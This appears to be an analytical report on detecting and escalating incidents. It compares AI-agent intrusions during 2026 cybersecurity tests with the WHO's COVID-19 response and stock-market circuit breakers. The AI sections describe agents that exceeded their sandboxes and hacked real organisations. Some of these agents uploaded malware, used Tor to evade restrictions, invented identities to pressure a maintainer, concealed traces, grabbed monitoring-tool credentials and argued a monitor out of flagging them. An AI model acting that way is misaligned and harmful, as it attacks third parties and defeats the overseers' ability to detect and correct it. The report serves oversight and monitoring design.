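Another way to reduce false alerts is to require a second, different signal before calling anyone. For example, one monitor might read the agent's reasoning while another watches its network traffic. Suppose the second signal also appears in 90 per cent of harmful runs, but in only 1 per cent of the harmless runs that the first monitor flagged. Requiring both signals leaves about 8 true alerts and 10 false ones. Nearly half the alerts are now real, and a small team can check them all.

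Requiring a second signal has two drawbacks. The developer misses about two harmful runs a day instead of one, and it detects the others later because it has to wait for the second signal. If that signal comes two hours after the first and the harm doubles every six hours, the harm grows by a further 26 per cent during the wait. A developer can avoid much of this by pausing the run at the first signal and calling a person at the second. In the example, that means pausing about 1,000 harmless runs out of a million.

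The gain also depends on the two signals failing independently. A legitimate hacking test may produce both alarming thoughts and alarming network traffic. If the second monitor also flags half of the first monitor's false alerts, 500 remain. At Hugging Face, correlating signals exposed the July intrusion only after the agents had been inside for some time.

### How the intrusions of 2026 came to light

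Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. Irregular, an AI-security company that several developers use, ran the test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, had a similar incident in its own testing.

| Incident | When it happened | How the developer or tester found out | Delay |
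|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three intrusions | April at the earliest | Its own review, 24 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth intrusion | January | Collecting records for an outside review, August | 6 to 8 months |
| Google, three intrusions | May | Learned of them at the end of July | 2 to 3 months |
| AISI, attempted attacks | 25 to 28 July | Network alert, 28 July | up to 3 days |

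Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company reviewed its test runs because OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, searched 141,006 runs and found all three intrusions by the next day. It told Irregular and the victims on 27 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

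Anthropic had the evidence in its own records for up to four months, and finding it took about a day once somebody looked, so the difficulty of detection explains little of the delay. Anthropic and Irregular both believed the tests had no internet connection, so they had no obvious reason to look for internet activity. FirstEnergy's operators had made a similar assumption about their alarms.

An automated defence reacted to one of the intrusions at the time. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later, after 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The removal protected other users, but Anthropic did not learn of the intrusion until its July review.

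The first review missed a group of transcripts (the records of what a model wrote and did) that included the fourth intrusion. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and the company had its model Claude review those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed more than 150,000 hours. The search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious. They involved seven runs, or roughly one in every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. Internet access is often innocent, so a monitor designed to find harm should raise fewer false alarms. In October Anthropic disclosed more unwanted activity by its agents, all of it less serious, including 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website, according to a New York Times report quoted by Willison (2026).

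Journalists brought the other two companies' cases to light. The Information broke the Meta story in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Meta confirmed the intrusion on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular and told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Meta's quoted statements do not include the date of the intrusion, so they cannot be used to work out how long it went unnoticed.

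Google confirmed its model's intrusions on 18 September, about seven weeks after learning of them. It had not thought that they required public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google told the Wall Street Journal, whose questions had prompted the confirmation, that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, pointed out that Google was by then one of the last large developers without a disclosed lapse. Google's reasons concern how serious the intrusions were, but other developers can learn even from a harmless intrusion, and Anthropic found its own cases only because OpenAI had published its.

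Outsiders have also found activity that developers had not reported. According to Willison, four independent researchers discovered OpenAI agents using public wikis to exchange messages, and three of them later reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of code, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation then searched its own sites and announced in October that it had found OpenAI agents there too. Their edits appear to go back to 12 May, nearly five months before the announcement.

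AISI was much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the agents had already been acting against real people and organisations for up to three days before the alert, which came from general network monitoring, and AISI had no monitor watching the test itself.

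### What AI developers watch now

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges a gap in the company's monitoring. Anthropic already monitored its internal coding agents, but it had watched only some high-risk evaluations live and generally reviewed a sample of transcripts from the rest afterwards. The runs behind its four intrusions each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live alert could have reached a person long before many of them ended.

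Hacking tests are also where an alert is most likely to be true. In AISI's evaluation, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. The hypothetical monitor from the worked example would catch 9 of those 10 and raise a false alert about once in every nine evaluations of that size. A real monitor would do worse, because a hacking test deliberately includes many actions that look hostile. But the base rate is thousands of times higher than in the example, so developers should have watched these tests first.

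Anthropic now runs a classifier (a program that sorts activity into categories) on its internal hacking tests. If an agent tries to break out or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has built a similar classifier for its higher-risk training and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said in October, in a report quoted by Willison, that the company has added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately if a model goes online in ways it should not. AISI is introducing live monitoring of its evaluations. These are the organisations' own accounts of what they monitor. Somani and colleagues warned in 2025 that detection depended on developers' tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and that anyone can modify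 and run an openly released model with hardly any oversight.

The time an alert takes to reach a person is harder to compare. OpenAI's target is 30 minutes. Anthropic promised an alert in its August post but gave no time limit. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI systems in critical infrastructure partly by the time from detection to containment. Publishing that figure would be useful, but on its own it would make a slow detector look fast. AISI would score under an hour, because the figure excludes the three days before the alert. A fair comparison also needs the time from the start of the activity.

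Monitors also need to be checked. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the recorded intrusions, the live blocking monitors caught them reliably, but the after-the-fact monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. That reasoning included an argument that the model's surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the argument as valid. Such a monitor would appear to be running normally while failing to flag problems, as FirstEnergy's alarm software did after the restart.

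The people who review alerts can fail in the same way. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use too long. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A developer could measure the problem by secretly planting harmful-looking test runs among the real ones and counting how many lead someone to act. This would test the monitor, the paging system and the reviewer together, which FirstEnergy's check of its server did not do.

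### Would a loss of control show?

All this monitoring assumes that there will be something to see. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that there will be, because loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually. It borrows a method from intelligence agencies called indications and warning, in which analysts list in advance what they would expect to observe before an attack and then watch for it. The institute proposes seven indicators:

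- scheming (covertly pursuing goals while appearing to cooperate)
- manipulation of people or other AI systems
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual drift in behaviour after deployment

Its warning scale runs from level 0, where nobody has observed any of these, to level 5, where the means of control have failed and corrective measures do not work.

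The AISI incident is hard to place on this scale. It happened in an evaluation, and Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled evaluations. But one agent invented identities, used them to pressure a real software maintainer and tried to cover its tracks. That resembles Level 4, which includes several indicators in a single case and evidence of strategic concealment. The institute wrote its scale as if evaluations were sealed off from the world, but in 2026 several were not. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which warning signs matter most, so a government that adopted the scale would have to decide such cases itself.

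The opposing view is that a capable system would hide the signs. A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well until the test ends, and Somani and colleagues caution that models may act differently in testing and in use. Some evidence suggests that models have the abilities needed to hide signs of trouble. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The agent in AISI's test edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone challenged it in public.

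Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of its four intrusions, and OpenAI's agents wrote openly about what they were doing. This is good evidence about how those models usually behave, but weaker evidence that hiding is rare, because an agent that hid successfully would not appear in the record.

The more places an agent has to hide its activity, the harder it is to avoid detection. It may be able to control what it writes in its reasoning, but its actions also leave traces in network traffic and on other people's machines. AISI caught its agent because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on a code-sharing site, and the disguised traffic was itself unusual. These traces help only while agents cannot access the monitors, and on 19 July OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. A developer concerned about hiding should therefore keep some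 records on systems that its agents cannot alter, and have someone compare them with what the agents report.

An AI incident that emerged gradually would be easier to handle only if someone recognised the signs in time. The 2003 blackout developed over an hour, and several organisations' instruments showed signs of it, but FirstEnergy's operators had at most 24 minutes left when they began to understand it.

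## Declaring an emergency and notifying others before the facts are in

FirstEnergy never declared an emergency on 14 August 2003, so its neighbours had to work out from their own instruments how much trouble it was in. Declaring an emergency early is hard because whoever raises the alarm may be wrong. The same problem arose in the first weeks of COVID-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) heard of the outbreak within about a day of the first official notices in Wuhan. It declared an international emergency 30 days later, and many governments did little until March.

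### The first signals

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) reconstructs the early weeks of the outbreak from interviews, published studies and WHO's internal correspondence. On 24 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to treatment. Genetic sequencing pointed to a new coronavirus similar to the one that causes SARS, which had spread internationally in 2003. On 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin linked to a seafood market.

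WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes the next day. Taiwan's disease control agency saw media reports and emailed WHO to ask for more information. WHO's system for scanning public sources picked up a machine translation of a Chinese news story posted on ProMED, a website that collects outbreak reports. WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin in which the Wuhan commission described 27 cases. All three routes began with published information rather than a formal notification from the Chinese government.

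WHO asked China for details on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January, when Chinese officials described 44 cases. It alerted all governments on 5 January, six days after the Wuhan notices.

It took longer to establish the most important fact, whether people could infect one another. There were hints by the end of December. In one family, chest scans showed similar patterns in a woman who had visited the market and in her husband and son, who had not. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. Chinese experts publicly confirmed human-to-human transmission on 20 January, three weeks after the notices.

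In the meantime, WHO said that human-to-human transmission was possible and recommended precautions for health workers. The Independent Panel thinks WHO could have told countries to assume transmission until the evidence showed otherwise. The Panel acknowledges that it has the benefit of hindsight, but the assumption was already reasonable on 5 January because respiratory viruses commonly spread between people.

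### What the International Health Regulations require

The International Health Regulations, which bind 197 states, are supposed to bring such news to WHO early. A national government that learns of an urgent health event has 48 hours to assess it. If the event could amount to an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making that assessment. Smallpox, polio, SARS and new subtypes of influenza qualify automatically. For any other event, officials use a decision instrument with four questions:

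- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers are enough to require a notification.

The new virus resembled SARS but was not SARS, so it was not on the automatic list. Such a list saves officials from having to judge each case, but it covers only threats already named. By the decision instrument's criteria, the Wuhan outbreak was plainly unusual and arguably serious by 31 December. But officials have to make those judgments themselves, and the 24 hours do not start until they have.

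Under the regulations, a government that cannot yet answer the four questions should still keep WHO informed. WHO may also use reports from other sources, as it did on 31 December, but it must ask the government concerned to verify them before acting on them. The government must send an initial reply within 24 hours.

WHO generally may not pass on information from a government until WHO has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that local control is likely to fail. This confidentiality makes early reporting less risky for the government, but it can also delay the warning to everyone else. The Independent Panel concluded that the regulations hinder rapid action more than they help it.

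### A divided committee

The International Health Regulations define an international emergency as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. WHO's director-general decides whether to declare one after consulting a committee of outside experts.

That committee met by teleconference on 22 January and split. It advised against a declaration, but the director-general recalled it the next day because Wuhan had announced new containment measures. According to WHO (2020), the members then heard that China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. The virus had passed along chains of four infections in Wuhan, and a preliminary estimate was that each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others. Japan, Thailand and South Korea also had cases. Several members still thought it too early to declare an emergency, given the "restrictive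 and binary nature" of the decision. The committee offered to meet again in about ten days and asked WHO to consider creating an intermediate level of alert.

The Independent Panel believes that the outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January. The definition supports this view because it requires a danger to other states and a possible need for coordination, and the virus had already crossed several borders. The committee members' hesitation is easier to understand as worry about the consequences of declaring an emergency. They had only one alert to use, the most serious one, and those with doubts preferred to wait.

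The committee changed its advice on 30 January, and the director-general declared an emergency the same day. China's confirmed cases had risen from 557 to 7,711 in a week. That increase probably overstates how fast the virus was spreading, because doctors were also looking harder for cases. WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020) gives 83 cases in 18 other countries, while the Panel gives 98. The committee thought countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases early and traced contacts. It did not recommend restricting travel or trade.

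### The lost month

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wuhan notifies its hospitals (30 December) | WHO learns of the outbreak (31 December) | 1 day |
| WHO learns of the outbreak (31 December) | WHO alerts all governments (5 January) | 5 days |
| WHO alerts all governments (5 January) | Chinese experts confirm human-to-human transmission (20 January) | 15 days |
| Chinese experts confirm transmission (20 January) | WHO declares an emergency (30 January) | 10 days |
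| WHO declares an emergency (30 January) | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic (11 March) | 41 days |

The longest delay came after WHO declared an emergency. The Independent Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month", and by 11 March there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. The Panel says governments delayed because most did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. The emergency declaration was the strongest warning WHO could legally give. Yet many governments took concerted action only after WHO used the word "pandemic", which has no legal meaning in the 2005 regulations.

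An earlier declaration might therefore have changed little on its own. If governments wasted most of the 41 days after 30 January, they may not have used another eight well. The Panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those that acted early, before they were certain, fared much better. This evidence is only suggestive, because the Panel chose countries with the best, worst and median outcomes, and several of the successful ones had learned from SARS. Some organisations acted before the declaration. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine research, was sponsoring vaccine candidates as early as 20 January, when there were fewer than 600 known cases worldwide. It already had a mandate to do this and did not need to wait for WHO's decision.

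Governments also had to find their own cases, which the United States struggled to do. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, began developing a test in mid-January. NPR's *CDC Report* (2020) revealed that a final quality check on 6 February suggested the kits could fail 33 per cent of the time, but the agency released them anyway. Public health laboratories had to verify the kits before using them on patients, and within days some reported that they could not verify them.

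The CDC's first COVID-19 test kit gave false positives. At first, the CDC's own laboratory was the only one in the country able to test patients' samples, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). A working kit followed in late February. The CDC later traced the false positives to contamination of one component and a design flaw in another, as BuzzFeed News' *The CDC Blames Contamination And Design Flaws For Its First Failed COVID-19* reports.

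The laboratories' checks stopped a faulty test from reaching patients, but too many laboratories depended on the same kit. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables several organisations because they share a component. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the laboratory leading the work had few resources, no written procedures for developing a test kit, and no proper oversight as the wider response grew. The CDC completed a framework for emergency responses in April 2022 and added guidance on laboratories that July.

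Early testing rules also hid the spread of the virus. The Independent Panel notes that testing outside China at first covered only people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from Wuhan. Most confirmed cases therefore had a link to China, which made local transmission look rarer than it was.

### What earlier action would have saved

Lai and colleagues estimated how earlier control measures would have affected the number of COVID-19 cases in China in *Effect of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions to Contain COVID-19 in China* (2020). They modelled infections in Chinese cities, using mobile phone data to represent travel between them. Starting the measures one week earlier would have led to 66 per cent fewer cases by the end of February. Starting two weeks earlier would have led to 86 per cent fewer, and three weeks to 95 per cent fewer.

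These results fit the rule that acting s days sooner multiplies the number of cases by 2^(−s/d), where d is the doubling time in days. The 66 per cent cut from acting a week sooner leaves 34 per cent of the cases, which implies a doubling time of about 4.5 days. The figures for two and three weeks imply slightly under 5 days.

The model assumes that the measures would have worked as well early on as they did later, when people knew about the danger and had a reason to comply. It also does not consider whether anyone could have justified them that early. Wuhan's lockdown began on 23 January. To get the larger benefit of acting three weeks earlier, a government would have had to impose a drastic measure on 2 January on the basis of a few dozen cases, when WHO was still waiting for China to describe the first 44. Acting one week earlier, on 16 January, was more realistic, but that was still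 four days before the public confirmation of human-to-human transmission.

### What changed afterwards

The 2024 amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. They add a "pandemic emergency", a level of alert above the international emergency. It applies to a communicable disease that needs rapid international action and that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. Each state must also designate an authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations. The amendments keep the 24-hour limit for notifications.

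The new level is meant to address the confusion of February and March 2020, when governments were waiting to hear the word "pandemic". It would not have helped the committee on 22 January, which wanted a level below the existing one. Member states considered adding such a level, called an "early action alert", but rejected it.

Eleven states initially rejected the amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven explained that their parliaments had to approve the changes first. The US government announced its rejection in July 2025, in HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025).

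According to a later count in WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, the amendments are in force for 184 of the 197 states, and Germany is no longer an exception. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia were exceptions because they had rejected an earlier change that shortened the timetable for amendments, so the new text was not due to bind them until September 2026.

### The cost of a false alarm

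WHO has also faced criticism for raising an alarm too readily. In June 2009 it declared the H1N1 influenza outbreak a pandemic. The disease proved milder than many had feared, and governments were left with large amounts of unused vaccine. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained of wasted public money, unjustified fear and secrecy about experts' links to drug companies. An independent review chaired by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing in 2011, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency committee secret. The memory of 2009 may have made people more cautious in 2020, although the emergency committee's published reason for caution that January was the lack of an intermediate alert.

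How sure someone should be before raising an alarm depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let q be the probability that the emergency is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the extra cost of raising a true one late. Raising the alarm now is better on average when

q > F / (F + M)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a late alarm does 100 units of harm, a false public declaration does 50 and an unnecessary confidential notice does 1. Declaring an emergency is then worthwhile once the probability of a real one exceeds 33 per cent, and sending a notice is worthwhile above about 1 per cent. A sensible system therefore sends confidential notices well before there is enough evidence for a public declaration. It also needs an intermediate step, because otherwise a 20 per cent probability would lead only to a confidential notice.

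People learn to ignore emergency declarations that keep proving unnecessary, just as they learn to ignore a monitor's false alarms. Confidential notices cause less of this problem because fewer people see them, but the recipients still need enough staff to read them.

### Reporting rules for AI

The newer AI laws require companies, rather than states, to report incidents.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
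|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority if the danger is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | The state government |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay for the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
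| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Serious incidents involving a signatory's model | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm | As for the AI Act |

Most of these duties begin only after harm has occurred. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU AI Act and SB 53 as they stood in April 2026. All four kinds of serious incident in the EU AI Act require harm, with a partial exception for infringements of fundamental rights. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues found one clear exception, SB 53's trigger for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

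The EU's code is somewhat broader, because a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable in itself. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further, covering a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, which were likely to narrow this difference.

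A developer often sees the dangerous event but not its results. It may detect the theft of a model's weights, for example, and never learn what the thief did with them, while the victims see the damage but don't know about the theft. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry and use it to argue for mandatory reporting, since the party with the earliest evidence also has the least incentive to share it. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in much the same position in July 2026. A rule that applies only after harm is confirmed would require the developer to confirm something that only the victim can see.

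### Testing the triggers on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues built their own framework for deciding which AI incidents need international attention. They drew on rules from health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, and reduced 27 candidate factors to eight criteria, which assessors apply in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Does a legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems?
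3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, assessors escalate at once, without waiting for harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, they assess the group together.
5. Has recognised harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
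7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near-miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere?

Each incident ends in one of three results. Assessors escalate it for international coordination, issue an alert to share information, or discard it.

The team applied the framework to ten incidents and escalated five: a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a network of websites that fed disinformation into AI training data. Two others led to alerts. Researchers reached an exposed database holding 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes, and a coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

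They discarded the last three cases. AI's role in an alleged ricin plot was unconfirmed, and a set of military targeting systems fell under an exclusion. In the third case, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. AI might have helped detect the threat, but it was not a cause of the shooting.

Gomez and colleagues draw on this exercise and their reading of the laws to identify four design patterns that cause authorities to miss incidents. One is requiring confirmed harm when the danger comes earlier. The International Health Regulations avoid this for the diseases on their automatic list. For example, countries must report a single case of smallpox even if no one else has caught it.

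A second pattern is to judge each incident alone. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but no single image would have reached a severe rating. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause. A similar rule could have helped OpenAI, whose staff handled the agents' activity in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July as separate problems.

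Thresholds can also be impractical. A developer cannot easily measure infringements of fundamental rights from its own data. SB 53 sets clear numerical thresholds for a catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but these exclude many incidents of moderate severity. DORA uses lower thresholds that a firm can check, such as an incident affecting more than 10 per cent of its users, lasting over 24 hours or reaching two or more EU countries.

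The fourth pattern is looking for separate events when the harm is continuous. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That incident has no particular start date. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers track the rate and report abnormal increases, as financial firms do with fraud losses. Developers would first need agreed categories of harm, continuous monitoring and enough data to establish what is normal.

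The criticism of harm-based triggers is persuasive because the laws explicitly require harm. The test is weaker evidence because it covers ten incidents that the team chose, applies the team's own framework rather than the laws, and does not measure how many false alarms the framework would raise. Some results also depended heavily on judgment. The deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity test when the assessors considered them in aggregate, but neither reached the required level in any single category of harm.

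The first criterion can also bring back the delay that the third one removes. Assessors discarded the ricin plot while AI's involvement was still unknown, as it often is early in an incident. The framework records how confident assessors are about AI's role, so a better rule would let a serious but unconfirmed case through as an alert. The framework avoids this problem with intent, which it leaves out because responders can rarely establish it at the start.

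### Applying a rule to 5 July 2026

When OpenAI opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, its staff between them knew of an unauthorised account on a compromised server, messages between agents and forbidden internet access. Even if SB 53 covered the research model involved, the law's harm-based triggers did not apply, because nobody had reported a death, an injury or stolen weights.

That leaves deception. Creating an unauthorised account might qualify, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deceptive, and the law also requires the behaviour to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report. Even if it had decided otherwise, the ordinary 15-day limit would have given it until 20 July, a week after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face.

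The four questions in the health regulations lead to a different result if "other states" is read as "other organisations". The known impact was not yet serious. But the event was unusual, as OpenAI later emphasised, and it could spread, because agents had already reached the internet once. Those two "yes" answers would have required a notice within 24 hours of the assessment. If OpenAI had made the assessment when it opened the incident, the notice would have been due at 19:50 on 6 July, the day before it resumed its evaluations and more than four days before agents obtained secret data from Hugging Face.

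A 72-hour limit would have expired on 8 July, after the agents regained internet access but more than two days before they obtained the data. A five-day limit would have expired less than nine hours before they obtained it. All these times assume that the people making the assessment knew about the events of May, but in fact the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board.

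A notice on 6 July would have been useful mainly for prompting someone outside OpenAI to ask what the agents were trying to do and whether it was safe to restart, though it could not have named Hugging Face as the next victim. The recipient would have needed the expertise to ask these questions. *AI Emergency Preparedness* recommended a government hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, with agreed triggers for activating response plans. Without such arrangements, a notice might have had as little effect as WHO's declaration had on many governments in February 2020.

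The health regulations' rule on verification might have helped more. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, an agency with a power like WHO's could have asked every major developer whether its agents were involved and required an initial reply within 24 hours. OpenAI would have had to search its outgoing traffic by 17 July, three days before it connected its agents to the break-in.

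## Automatic stops that act before people can

On 28 April 2025, the first large group of power plants disconnected from Spain's electricity grid at 12:32:57, and the lines to France switched off 24 seconds later. Only an automatic rule can act in time at that speed, so a duty to notify others within 24 hours would not have helped the grid's operators. Stock exchanges have long used automatic stops, and US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988. Some of these stops worked, and one probably made a panic worse. In other cases, exchanges had no stop when they needed one.

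### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC and the CFTC, the US regulators of shares and futures, published a joint report on their investigation of the crash that September. Their account begins at 2:32 pm New York time, when prices were already falling and a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on its shares. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The company set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

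Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began selling them, mostly to one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the program sold faster. Meanwhile, other buyers withdrew. The buy orders waiting in the E-mini market shrank to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

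At 2:45:28, after the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. Such a short pause could work because the market had too few buy orders, which computers can supply in seconds.

The stock exchanges had no matching pause, and many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, and their staff were still deciding whether to restart them. With these firms out of the market, some orders were filled at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to trade at, as low as one cent and as high as $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from the securities' 2:40 prices.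 The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

The existing market-wide halt was not triggered because the Dow Jones index fell by only about 9 per cent. The threshold was 10 per cent earlier in the day and 20 per cent after 2:30 pm. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, urged regulators to require brief pauses like its own, with uniform price limits across all share and futures markets.

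The causes are still in dispute. In a survey that June, over 80 per cent of US retail advisers mainly blamed reliance on computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, which used the futures exchange's trading records, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, because they traded as they had on the previous three days. They could still have made it worse, since the same strategy can have a different effect once other buyers have left.

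In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with spoofing, or placing large sell orders to push prices down while intending to cancel them. He pleaded guilty the following year. The authorities said that his orders had contributed to the imbalance that day, but also that he switched his program off at about 2:40 pm, just before the steepest fall. Researchers cannot tell how much his orders mattered, because they cannot rerun the afternoon without him or see the code that other firms were using. The exchange's rule stopped the fall while nobody knew the cause, which is a large advantage in an AI incident, where attribution tends to come late.

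### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a software function that it had stopped using nine years earlier. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

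Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. No second person checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function, so orders meant for the new code started the old function on the eighth server. That function had originally counted the shares bought and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting, so nothing stopped the server. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

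Knight had a warning 89 minutes before the market opened. From 8:01 am, its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old function by name. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. But their monitoring tool did not display the account's limit, and its figures were late and inaccurate when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large position came from.

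Knight's staff made matters worse when they tried to fix the problem. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then started the old function too. The router stayed connected to the market while staff searched for the problem, because Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and owed $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. If these positions grew steadily, they grew by nearly $150 million a minute and passed the limit in under a second. A working limit would have stopped the router before anyone had time to make the repair that spread the fault. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already had them for some strategies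 in one of its trading groups.

### How the market safeguards work

After the flash crash, US exchanges introduced price bands for single shares. The system now works in four steps:

1. A computer calculates a reference price for each share, normally its average over the previous five minutes.
2. It sets a band around that price, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies, and exchanges refuse trades outside the band.
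3. If the best available price stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes.
4. The exchange reopens the share with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price.

The exchanges also tightened the market-wide halt and based it on the S&P 500. If the index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent brings a second 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The first two thresholds do not apply after 3:25 pm.

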